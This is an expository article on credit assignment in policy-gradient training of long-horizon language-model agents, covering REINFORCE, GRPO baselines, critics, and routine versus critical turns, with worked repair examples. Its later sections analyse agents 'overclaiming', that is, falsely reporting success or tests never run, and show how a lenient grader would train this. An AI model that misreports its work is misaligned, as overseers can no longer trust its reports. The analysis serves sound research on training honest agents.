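# Which parts of a long agent episode policy gradient training shapes

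## How policy gradient training turns one reward into thousands of token updates

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a shell, a file editor or a search engine. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The optimiser usually uses a policy gradient method, where the "policy" is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over what to write next.

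Agents often get a score only once, at the end of an episode. A coding agent may spend half an hour reading files, editing them and running tests, and then get a 1 or 0 depending on whether a hidden test suite passes. Training has to use that one number for both the first file search and the closing message to the user.

### What a long episode contains

An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the agent's last message. It consists of *turns*, each of which is one model output, usually followed by the result of a tool call. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) formalize this for agents that search the web. At each turn $t$, the model produces some reasoning $I_t$ and an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The last turn has reasoning and an answer but no observation.

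Coding episodes have the same structure but end differently. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for an agent that resolves bug reports in real software repositories. The agent has separate tools for searching, reading files, editing files, running shell commands and submitting. Its instructions are to read the relevant code, make the smallest change that solves the task, inspect the result, run the tests and submit. In practice, an episode involves searching and reading for a while, then an edit, perhaps a failed test run, more reading and another edit.

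Once the fix works, the agent may still have to do cleanup and write a final report. *Cleanup* means removing temporary files, processes, debugging code and other leftovers. The *final report* is the agent's account of what it did and what resulted. Cui and colleagues' agent hardly does either, because its instructions require it to put temporary scripts in a separate directory from the start and forbid it to attach a summary when it submits. No training algorithm can directly shape the final report in such a set-up, because the agent doesn't write one.

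Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. Late in training, it averaged 60.4 tool-call turns and about 17,800 generated tokens per attempt, under a cap of 100 interactions. A larger agent that Cui and colleagues trained averaged 113.5 turns and 29,447 output tokens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The two agents therefore wrote about 295 and 260 tokens per turn. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts agent episodes at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, but most of the difference is presumably text that the tools returned. A final report of 300 tokens would be less than 2% of what Liufu and colleagues' agent writes per attempt.

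Set-ups also differ in what they grade. In Yin and colleagues' work, the reward is a function of the question and the final answer, so the last turn is graded directly. In the coding set-ups, a test suite runs on the repository as the agent left it, and nothing the agent writes about its own work affects the test result.

### From one reward to a gradient

Write $\tau$ for an episode, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $R(\tau)$ for the episode's *return*, the sum of its rewards. With a single *outcome reward* at the end, the return simply is that reward. Training tries to maximise the expected return, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate a test suite with respect to the model's weights. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, goes through the standard way round this, which is to differentiate the probability of the episode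 instead. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

The probability of an episode is a long product. Some factors are the model's: the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ that it takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, where the situation is everything that has happened so far. The others are the environment's: the probability that the shell or the search engine responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. What remains is

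$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient. To use it, a developer samples episodes, computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for everything the model wrote, multiplies by the reward, averages, and takes a small step along the result. The gradient of the log-probability is called the *score vector*. It has one entry for every weight in the model and points in the direction that would make this action more likely in this situation. The reward only scales the vector and, when negative, reverses it.

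The derivation also explains why the trainer masks tool results, which sit in the same stream of text as the model's own words. In Liufu and colleagues' code, prompts and observations get zero weight in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Their probabilities are the environment's factors, so they contribute no gradient. They still matter as part of $s_t$, the context in which the model chose its next token. In the pipeline from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), the trainer takes as input only token log-probabilities, masks that mark the model's own actions, a reward for each episode and some metadata.

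The plain REINFORCE gradient is the same whether we treat a token, a turn or the whole episode as the action, as Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, correcting an earlier statement of his about multi-step training. An action can only affect rewards that come after it, so an estimator can multiply each score vector by just the sum of later rewards. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, that sum is $R$ at every position, from the first token to the last.

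### Baselines and advantages

Plain REINFORCE makes any behaviour that earns a positive reward more likely. Stanford's lecture *Policy Gradients* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated humanoid rewarded for its forward velocity. Falling on its face moves it forwards, so the gradient from that attempt pushes the policy towards falling, even when other attempts in the batch walk or run. The solution is to subtract a reference score, the *baseline*, from every reward. If the baseline is the average reward, attempts that do worse than average get a negative multiplier.

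It is not obvious that this is allowed, since it changes the multiplier on every action. But the expected update stays the same. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right] = b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

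The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so no change of weights can raise them all together. A push that is equally strong for every action therefore averages out to zero. Subtracting a baseline adds such a push, so it leaves the *signal*, the expected update, unchanged and affects only the *noise*, the random variation of the update from one batch of episodes to the next.

The baseline may depend on the situation, and a natural choice is the *value* $V(s)$, the expected final reward given everything that has happened so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines $Q(s,a)$ as the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from there. It defines the *advantage* as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. If a coding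 agent currently fixes a certain bug 30% of the time, and opening a file raises its chances to 80%, then opening that file has an advantage of $+0.5$.

In these terms the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Weighting each action's score vector by its advantage gives the same expected gradient as REINFORCE, though the two formulas look very different on any one episode. REINFORCE multiplies every score vector by the same number, whereas the advantage is specific to each action and reflects how that action changed the chances of success. The true advantages are unknown, so every practical method has to estimate them.

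### One number for the whole episode

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes about the simplest estimate possible. The model attempts the same task $G$ times. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The trainer then assigns $\hat{A}_i$ to every token the model wrote in attempt $i$. This is an *episode-level advantage*. The rule was first applied to school and competition mathematics, with 64 samples per question and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Developers now use it on episodes of a hundred turns.

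If four episodes on one bug earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+1$. If each episode has 17,800 generated tokens, the optimiser receives 71,200 multipliers, each $+1$ or $-1$, all derived from four test results. Implementations calculate advantages differently. Cui and colleagues compare each reward with the mean of the *other* episodes and, in their own method, don't divide by the standard deviation. Liufu and colleagues also use the mean of the other episodes, but divide by the standard deviation of those episodes.

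| Episode | Reward | *DeepSeekMath* | Cui and colleagues | Liufu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | +0.67 | +1.15 |
| B | 0 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −1.15 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −1.15 |
| D | 1 | +1.00 | +0.67 | +1.15 |

The baseline must not depend on the action, and leaving an episode out of its own baseline meets that condition. Including it does little harm, since that only shrinks every advantage by the factor $(G-1)/G$, here three quarters. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If all four episodes had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute no gradient. Cui and colleagues discard such groups and sample again.

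Suppose that in episode A the agent fixes the bug, deletes its debugging script and reports accurately. In B it fails and reports that a test still fails. In C it also fails, but claims success. In D it fixes the bug, but leaves its script in the repository and claims to have run tests that it never ran. C and D are cases of *overclaiming*, which means reporting work or success that the agent's own record contradicts. GRPO makes the accurate report in A and the false one in D more likely, with the same weight on each token. It makes both the false report in C and the honest admission in B less likely.

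Objections to GRPO for agents usually start from episodes in which good and bad actions get the same credit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) argues that a successful episode can contain mistakes which the agent later corrects, and that a positive advantage on those mistakes misleads the model. Zhang points out that in a failed episode, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Both are right about a single episode. Over many episodes, though, attempts that contain a damaging mistake succeed less often than attempts that avoid it, and the average update comes to reflect that. Uniform credit is therefore mainly a problem of noise rather than bias. If the agent reliably corrects the kind of mistake *LOGIGEN* describes, the mistake doesn't lower the outcome reward, so even perfect credit assignment on that reward wouldn't train the model to avoid it.

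### What a critic adds

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, estimates an advantage for each token using a second model, the *critic*, which is trained to predict the value at each point of the episode. In the simplest version, an action's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from before the action to after it. PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines this change with the changes at later steps. PPO also clips the update, so that it stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved too far from where it was at sampling time. GRPO also uses clipping but has no critic.

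In Episode D, the fix is already in the repository when the agent writes its false report, so a good critic would predict a reward close to 1 both before and after the report. The one-step estimate would therefore give the report's tokens an advantage near zero, while GRPO gives them $+1$.

Good critics are hard to train, however. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for omitting the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes more memory and computation, and when the reward arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO needs no critic but uses more samples. Developers often run it with far more attempts per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because it computes an attempt's advantage only by comparing it with other attempts at the same prompt. Yang and colleagues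 report that methods without a critic dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that critics would help most on long tasks.

Even then, some tokens can receive a different advantage. When Liufu and colleagues' agent produces an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning, the trainer replaces the advantage of that message's tokens with $-5$, regardless of the episode's outcome. In one variant of their method, a failed first attempt shares the reward of a successful retry. When they removed the penalty from this variant, the training success rate fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps. They did not test removing it under their standard rewards, so the variant may have contributed to the collapse.

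### Which tokens move in a consistent direction

Each update in Liufu and colleagues' GRPO run uses eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, which gives 128 test results for roughly 2.3 million generated tokens. Unless all eight attempts at a task have the same outcome, every token in them gets a nonzero multiplier, so in a sense the reward trains everything the agent writes. But the weights move by the sum of the tokens' contributions. Contributions that agree from one episode to the next add up to a change in behaviour, while those that disagree mostly cancel and leave a random residue. Whether a turn's contributions agree depends on whether its action can change the final reward (a *critical* turn) or cannot (a *routine* turn).

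Training on outcome rewards may leave late behaviours, such as cleanup and final reports, undertrained because the reward doesn't measure them. By the time the agent tidies up and writes its report, it has usually finished the work that the hidden tests check, so the few hundred tokens that remain may not affect the score. Distance from the reward can't be the reason, since the last turns are the closest to it and the multiplier in GRPO doesn't shrink towards the end of an episode.

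The rival explanation is that training shapes late behaviours effectively, but towards what the grader sees. A grader that reads the final report without checking it against the record would reward a convincing report even if it were false. If late behaviours are undertrained, an agent's final reports should look much as they did before reinforcement learning began, whereas misdirected training should have changed them in the direction the grader rewards.

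## Finding the steps that can receive a learning signal

The final reward can train a turn only if the agent's choice at that turn changes the chance of earning that reward. We can find such turns by tracking this chance, called the value, from the start of an episode to its end and noting which actions change it.

### How the variance of the reward divides among turns

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the value is the probability of success. That probability already takes into account everything the agent might do next. If it is 0.5, the next action may raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, but the average over possible actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take them, has to be 0.5. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tasks in which an action always has the same effect. If the environment responds randomly, the average must include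 its possible responses too. A quantity whose expected level after the next step equals its current level is called a *martingale*.

Each turn moves the value in two stages. First the agent picks an action, which takes the expected reward from $V(s_t)$ to $Q(s_t, a_t)$. This change is the advantage $A_t$. Then the environment responds, which takes it from $Q(s_t, a_t)$ to $V(s_{t+1})$. If we write $\delta_t$ for the second change,

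$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = A_t + \delta_t .$$

Now add up these changes over all $T$ turns. The intermediate values cancel, and after the last turn the value is just the reward itself, so

$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t .$$

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) calls the first sum skill and the second luck. In its example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Choosing the numbers has an advantage of zero because every choice has the same expected prize, so the difference in their winnings comes entirely from the draw.

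To get the variance of the reward, square both sides and average. Every term on the right has mean zero given what came before it. By the time a later term occurs, the earlier ones are fixed numbers, and a fixed number times something with mean zero averages to zero. All the cross-products therefore vanish and only the squares remain:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[A_t^2] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\delta_t^2] .$$

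*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general version with a term for the randomness of the starting situation. We can leave that term out because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$, the left-hand side is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. All the turns share this variance, and its maximum is the same whether an episode has five turns or a hundred.

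Many tasks provide almost no learning signal. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. GRPO with those groups of eight would get no gradient from these 105 tasks, whatever the agent did on any individual turn, because all eight runs of each task had the same outcome.

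### A 40-turn repair

In an invented example, an agent has 40 turns to fix a bug in a repository, and hidden tests determine the reward. The agent currently succeeds half the time, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. We assume the same command always gives the same output, so every $\delta_t$ is zero and all of the variance comes from the agent's own choices.

At turn 5 the agent decides which component contains the bug, and it is right half the time. A right diagnosis raises the chance of success to 0.8 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2, so the advantage is $+0.3$ or $-0.3$ and its variance is 0.09.

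At turn 15 the agent writes its fix, which determines the outcome. After a correct diagnosis, the fix works 80% of the time, with an advantage of $+0.2$ when it works and $-0.8$ when it doesn't. The variance of the advantage is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. After a wrong diagnosis, the fix still works 20% of the time, because the agent sometimes notices its error while writing it. The advantage is then $+0.8$ when the fix works and $-0.2$ when it doesn't, so the variance is again 0.16.

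| Diagnosis (turn 5) | Fix (turn 15) | Share of episodes | Advantage at turn 5 | Advantage at turn 15 | Reward minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Works | 40% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Right | Fails | 10% | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Works | 10% | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | Fails | 40% | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

In every row, the two advantages add up to the last column, as the identity requires. The two variances add up to $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, which is the entire budget, so the variance is zero at each of the other 38 turns, including the first file search at turn 2, the cleanup at turns 38 and 39, and the final report at turn 40.

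Real repairs are less tidy than the example. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) examined runs of three coding agents and found that even among failed runs, 72–81% identified the right files, and that success depended more on the code change itself. Turn 5 therefore probably gets too large a share.

Shen and colleagues measured how the value changes in actual failed runs. They rebuilt the state of the repository at many points in each run, restarted the agent repeatedly from each point, and used the fraction of restarts that succeeded as the value. They did this for 47 failed runs, averaging 331 restarts per run. In some failures, which they call cliffs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total drop in value. In the others, which they call erosion, the value fell over several steps. All 47 runs had a point of no return, after which the chance of success was below 15%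 with 95% confidence at each measured point. So there may be more critical choices than in the example, but a failed run can still contain a long stretch in which the agent's choices have little effect on whether it succeeds.

### When a turn gets an expected update

A turn's share of the variance also limits how strongly training can change the agent's behaviour there. In a given situation $s$, the expected update from that turn is $g(s) = \mathbb{E}_a[A(s,a)\, u(s,a)]$, where $u$ is the score vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applying this along each direction in the space of weights gives

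$$\|g(s)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[A(s,a)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[\|u(s,a)\|^2\right]} .$$

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves this bound for a whole attempt treated as one action, and the same proof works for a single turn. The first factor is the spread of true advantages across the actions the policy might take. The second is the typical size of the score vector, which shrinks towards zero as the policy's probability concentrates on one action. A turn therefore gets no expected update if all its actions are equally good, or if the policy always takes the same one.

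A choice between two options shows how much the second condition matters. Let the policy pick the first option with probability $p$, and let $D$ be how much higher the chance of success is after the first option than after the second. Suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of the choice. The score is then $1-p$ when the agent picks the first option and $-p$ when it picks the second, and the expected update comes out as

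$$g = p(1-p)\,D .$$

For the diagnosis at turn 5, $p = 0.5$ and $D = 0.6$, so the expected update is 0.15. Suppose that after more training the agent gets the diagnosis right 99% of the time. A wrong diagnosis would do as much harm as before, so $D$ is still 0.6, but the expected update falls to about 0.006 because the agent rarely gets it wrong and has few failures to learn from.

The same thing happens when the agent nearly always chooses badly. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) showed that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever its rewards have a small standard deviation, whether the average reward is high or low. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve this, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with little variance in reward still contribute a negligible part of it.

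Since both factors depend on the policy, the turns that get an update change during training. The training method in *R³L* (2026) finds the turn where an attempt went wrong and retries from there. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the average position of that turn moved from about step 2 to beyond step 6 during training. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it moved from about step 2 to beyond step 12. These shifts probably happened because the agent had learned to get the early steps right. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average rose from 1 to 4 and then fell back to around 1, so the turn doesn't always move later.

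### Variance that carries signal and variance that doesn't

*PivotRL* (2026), a method from NVIDIA for training agents on selected turns, has a theorem that comes close to showing that variance decides how large the gradient is at each step. For a single turn, the size of the natural gradient, which measures an update by how much the policy's behaviour changes rather than by how far the weights move, equals the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's actions. But the theorem assumes that a verifier scores each action immediately, so it covers only variance that comes from differences between the actions.

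An outcome reward mixes those differences with a lot of other variation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the episode-level advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, into three parts for any turn:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \underbrace{V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{inherited from earlier}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{this action}} \;+\; \underbrace{R - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{still to come}} .$$

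In the repair, the variance of each part looks like this:

| Turn | Inherited from earlier | This action | Still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (diagnosis) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 15 (fix) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40 (report) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The slogan is true only if "variance" means the variance of the *true* advantage across the actions that the policy still takes. GRPO's multiplier is the same number at all three turns, so its total variance is also the same at each, and using that variance would wrongly predict as much learning at turn 40 as at turn 15.

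The remaining variance is error in the estimate. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the error of a credit signal as its mean squared distance from the true advantage. For the episode-level advantage in the repair, this error equals the total minus the "this action" column. It is 0.16 at turn 5, 0.09 at turn 15 and 0.25 at turn 40, so the report at turn 40 gets the least accurate credit of the three.

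Li and colleagues argue that the inherited and later parts can outweigh the true advantage and even reverse the update. This does happen in individual episodes, since one in five right diagnoses at turn 5 ends in failure and gets a negative multiplier. Over many episodes, though, neither part biases the update. The inherited part is already fixed when the agent acts, so it works like a baseline. The later part averages to zero whichever action the agent takes. With GRPO's multipliers of $+1$ and $-1$, right diagnoses get an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$ and wrong ones get $-0.6$. These averages equal the true advantages divided by the standard deviation of 0.5.

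Noise in the grader also makes rewards vary without providing a learning signal. If a grader assigned rewards by tossing a coin, the reward variance would be 0.25, the highest possible, but the agent would learn nothing. *RAGEN-2* recommends training on the prompts whose rewards vary most, and acknowledges that this variation may come from noisy evaluation. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this selection raised the best success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters from 17% to 38%. Sokoban's rules determine the score exactly, but with an unreliable grader, the same selection could favour the prompts with the noisiest grades.

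### Routine turns

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines routine and critical turns exactly. A situation is *routine* under a given policy if the final reward has the same probability distribution after every action the policy might take there. Otherwise it is *critical*. The *decision density* is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns, which in the repair is 2 out of 40, or 0.05. In the paper's example, which also involves a coding agent, deciding whether a bug is in the parser or the optimiser is critical. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, it makes little difference whether it runs the full test suite, runs only the failing test or opens a saved log.

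For a reward of 0 or 1, a turn is routine exactly when every action has an advantage of zero. With finer-grained rewards, equal expected rewards are not enough to make a turn routine. Suppose one action always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a GRPO group of three where the other two attempts scored 0, the first action gets an advantage of $+1.41$. The second gets $+1.41$ if the reward is 1 and 0 if the reward is 0, so its average is only $+0.71$. On a task where the other attempts usually score 0, GRPO would therefore train the agent to prefer the first action, even though both have an expected reward of 0.5.

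Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at a similar idea by measuring how much information an action carries about the eventual return, given the situation. This information is zero exactly when the turn is routine. They use the measure to argue against the common view that learning is hard because rewards are rare. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would make rewards frequent, but it would teach the agent nothing more about which actions to take.

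Pernot and Retault prove that routine turns get an expected update of zero even when every token in the episode has the same nonzero multiplier. The argument has four steps:

1. Take an attempt that has reached a routine situation $s$, and hold the rewards of the other attempts in its group fixed. If the multiplier depends on returns alone, it now depends only on this attempt's own reward.
2. For each possible action $a$, average the multiplier over everything that could happen afterwards. Since the turn is routine, the reward has the same distribution after every action, so this average is the same number $c$ for all of them.
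3. The expected contribution of the turn is therefore $c \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. This sum is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does no harm: the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.
4. This is true whatever the other attempts scored, so averaging over their scores still gives zero.

At a routine turn, in other words, the whole multiplier acts as a baseline.

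The result requires the multiplier to depend only on returns, though it may use the group's mean or standard deviation. The penalty of $-5$ that Liufu and colleagues attach to malformed messages breaks this condition because it depends on what the agent wrote, and it can train behaviour at turns that have no effect on the tests. Weighting tokens by episode length can also break the condition if the action changes that length. The proof covers only the plain gradient, without clipping.

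Pernot and Retault acknowledge that exactly routine turns are rare, and they list a theory of approximately routine turns as an open problem. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound already limits the update at such turns when the reward is 0 or 1. If no action at a turn changes the chance of success by more than 0.01, the expected update from the true advantages is at most 0.01 times the typical size of the score vector.

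Behaviour can still change when the expected update is zero, because random updates accumulate. In the simple model that *RAGEN-2* analyses, each update is independent noise, and the expected squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates. Because turns share weights, training the agent to write better fixes at turn 15 could also change how it writes its report at turn 40, for better or worse. The proof doesn't cover such side effects.

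Nobody seems to have measured the decision density of a real language-model agent under an outcome reward, but *PivotRL* offers a rough indication. It sampled turns at random from demonstrations on SWE-Bench and $\tau^2$-bench, a test of conversational tool use, and had the model try several actions at each. At 71% of the turns, the actions either all passed the verifier or all failed. But the verifier checked whether each action was acceptable at that point, not whether the episode succeeded. An unacceptable action may be easy to recover from, and two acceptable ones may lead to different outcomes, so the true share of routine turns could be higher or lower.

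Reading the transcript does not reliably find the critical turns either. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. The chance did not fall at 64 of them. Some measurements used as few as 16 restarts before the step and 16 after, so a real drop of 0.1 could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, 43 of the models' 162 answers pointed to steps after the run was already almost certain to fail.

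### The cleanup and the report

By turn 38 of the repair, nothing the agent does next can change whether the hidden tests pass. The reward is the same whether it deletes its debugging script or leaves it. Turns 38 and 39 are routine, and so is the report at turn 40.

Suppose that after a failed repair, the agent claims success with probability 0.6 and admits failure with probability 0.4. GRPO gives both reports a multiplier of $-1$. This looks as though it should discourage false claims, since they are the more common report after a failure, but it doesn't. Consider the log-odds of claiming success. The score is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ for a claim and $-0.6$ for an admission. Over 100 failed episodes we expect:

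| Report after a failure | Episodes | Score | Multiplier | Total push towards claiming success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success | 60 | +0.4 | −1 | −24 |
| Admits failure | 40 | −0.6 | −1 | +24 |

The pushes cancel exactly. Training pushes against false claims more often, but each push against an admission is stronger because the score is larger for the less likely report. The pushes would also cancel at any other probability, and with the positive multiplier that follows a successful repair. An actual batch won't split exactly 60 to 40, so training will push the agent one way or the other for reasons unrelated to honesty. Ten failures with seven false claims would push the agent away from claiming success by 1.0, and ten with five false claims would push it towards claiming success by the same amount.

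A turn gets an expected update only if the reward depends on the action taken there. The report gets none, but not because it comes last. The file search at turn 2 comes before every critical turn and gets none either. If cleaning up occasionally deleted a file that the tests need, turn 38 would become critical, and the reward would train the agent not to clean up, since doing so could only lower its score.

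In a variant of this example, the reward also depends on the report. Passing the tests still earns 1, but an agent that fails and admits it earns 0.2, while one that fails and claims success earns 0. After a failure, the expected reward is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, so an admission has an advantage of $+0.12$ and a false claim has an advantage of $-0.08$. The expected push on the log-odds of claiming success is $-0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = -0.048$, so the agent learns to admit failure more often.

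The last turn even has an advantage over earlier ones. Nothing happens after it, so the "still to come" part of its credit is zero, provided the grader is consistent. A bad fix at turn 15 can cause failure after a right diagnosis at turn 5, but no later mistake can affect the credit for an honest report at the last turn. The inherited part of the credit remains. The average reward over all episodes is now 0.54, so before any division by the standard deviation, an honest admission gets $0.2 - 0.54 = -0.34$ and a false claim gets $-0.54$. Both are negative, but the agent learns from the difference between them. If the grader accepted false claims, that difference would reverse, and the agent would learn to overclaim at turn 40 just as directly.

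## Estimating how much noise covers that signal

For turns that can't affect the reward, the update averages to zero only over infinitely many episodes. Training uses batches of perhaps a hundred, so each batch still pushes the policy's behaviour on those turns in a random direction. The size of these pushes determines how many episodes the optimiser needs before the useful part of the update stands out, and how much behaviour that doesn't affect the reward changes in the meantime.

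### From the first turn to the last

The three-part split in *RTPO* (Li and colleagues) shows where this noise comes from. In the 40-turn repair, all of the 0.25 variance comes from later turns for any turn before the diagnosis at turn 5, and from earlier turns for any turn after the fix at turn 15.

The same happens in any episode. When a turn ends, its share of the variance moves from the later part to the inherited part, so the later part can only shrink as the inherited part grows.

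At a routine turn the two parts always add up to 0.25, but they have different effects. The agent may run the same file search at turn 2 in two episodes and get a positive multiplier in one and a negative multiplier in the other, depending on what it does afterwards. At turn 40, the agent's earlier work alone has already determined the sign of the multiplier on its report.

Li and colleagues describe this inherited part as a bias. In a group of $G$ attempts, it shifts the average multiplier in situation $s$ by $\frac{G-1}{G}\left(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R]\right)$. With eight attempts in the group, the shift for a report after a failed repair is $\frac{7}{8}(0 - 0.5) \approx -0.44$. This shift biases the advantage estimate but, like any baseline, does not bias the expected gradient.

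The inherited part of the noise is also easier to remove, since subtracting the value of the current situation cancels it completely. Comparing several continuations from the same turn, as RTPO does, has much the same effect. No baseline can cancel future randomness, because it depends on choices the agent hasn't made yet. Reducing it takes more continuations or a critic that can evaluate the situation after the action.

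*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) states that in the middle of a mathematical solution, telling a 55% chance of success from a 60% chance takes hundreds of continuations. (For the difference to be twice its standard error, we would need about 780 from each position.) The paper argues that near the end the outcome is settled, so single samples provide reliable gradients. This makes sense in mathematics, where the last tokens contain the graded answer. For an ungraded report, one sample reliably measures the *reward* but not the report's contribution to it, which is zero.

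For agents that gather information about a hidden fact, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) prove in *ECHO* a limit on how accurately any function of the final reward can assign credit to each turn. If an estimate of a turn's advantage uses only the episode's total return, its mean squared error is at least the average variance of the true advantage among episodes with the same return.

Among successful repairs, 80% had a right diagnosis at turn 5, with an advantage of $+0.3$, and 20% had a wrong one, with an advantage of $-0.3$. The best single guess at this advantage is $+0.18$ for a successful episode and $-0.18$ for a failed one, with a mean squared error of about 0.058. Using the episode-level advantage, $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, gives an error of 0.16, while always guessing zero gives 0.09. So on any one episode, the episode-level advantage is a worse estimate than zero, and it is useful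 only because its errors cancel over many episodes.

### How routine turns dilute the signal

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so the episode's contribution to the gradient is that advantage times the sum of its score vectors, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the credit a token gets for other tokens' contributions "aliased credit", and argues that it makes critical steps hard to distinguish from filler.

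Pernot and Retault calculate the effect of this noise by comparing the *signal-to-noise ratio* under episode-level credit with the ratio under turn-level credit from a perfect critic. The ratio is the size of the expected update divided by the standard deviation of the actual update.

In the repair example, suppose each routine turn is an even choice between two options, and training adjusts a separate log-odds for each of the 38 routine choices, for the diagnosis, and for writing a working fix. Episode-level credit multiplies each score by the reward minus its mean, which is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. At a routine turn the score is also $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so each episode pushes the choice by 0.25 in a random direction, with a variance of 0.0625.

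| Part of the update | Average push | Variance with episode-level credit | Variance with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Fix | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
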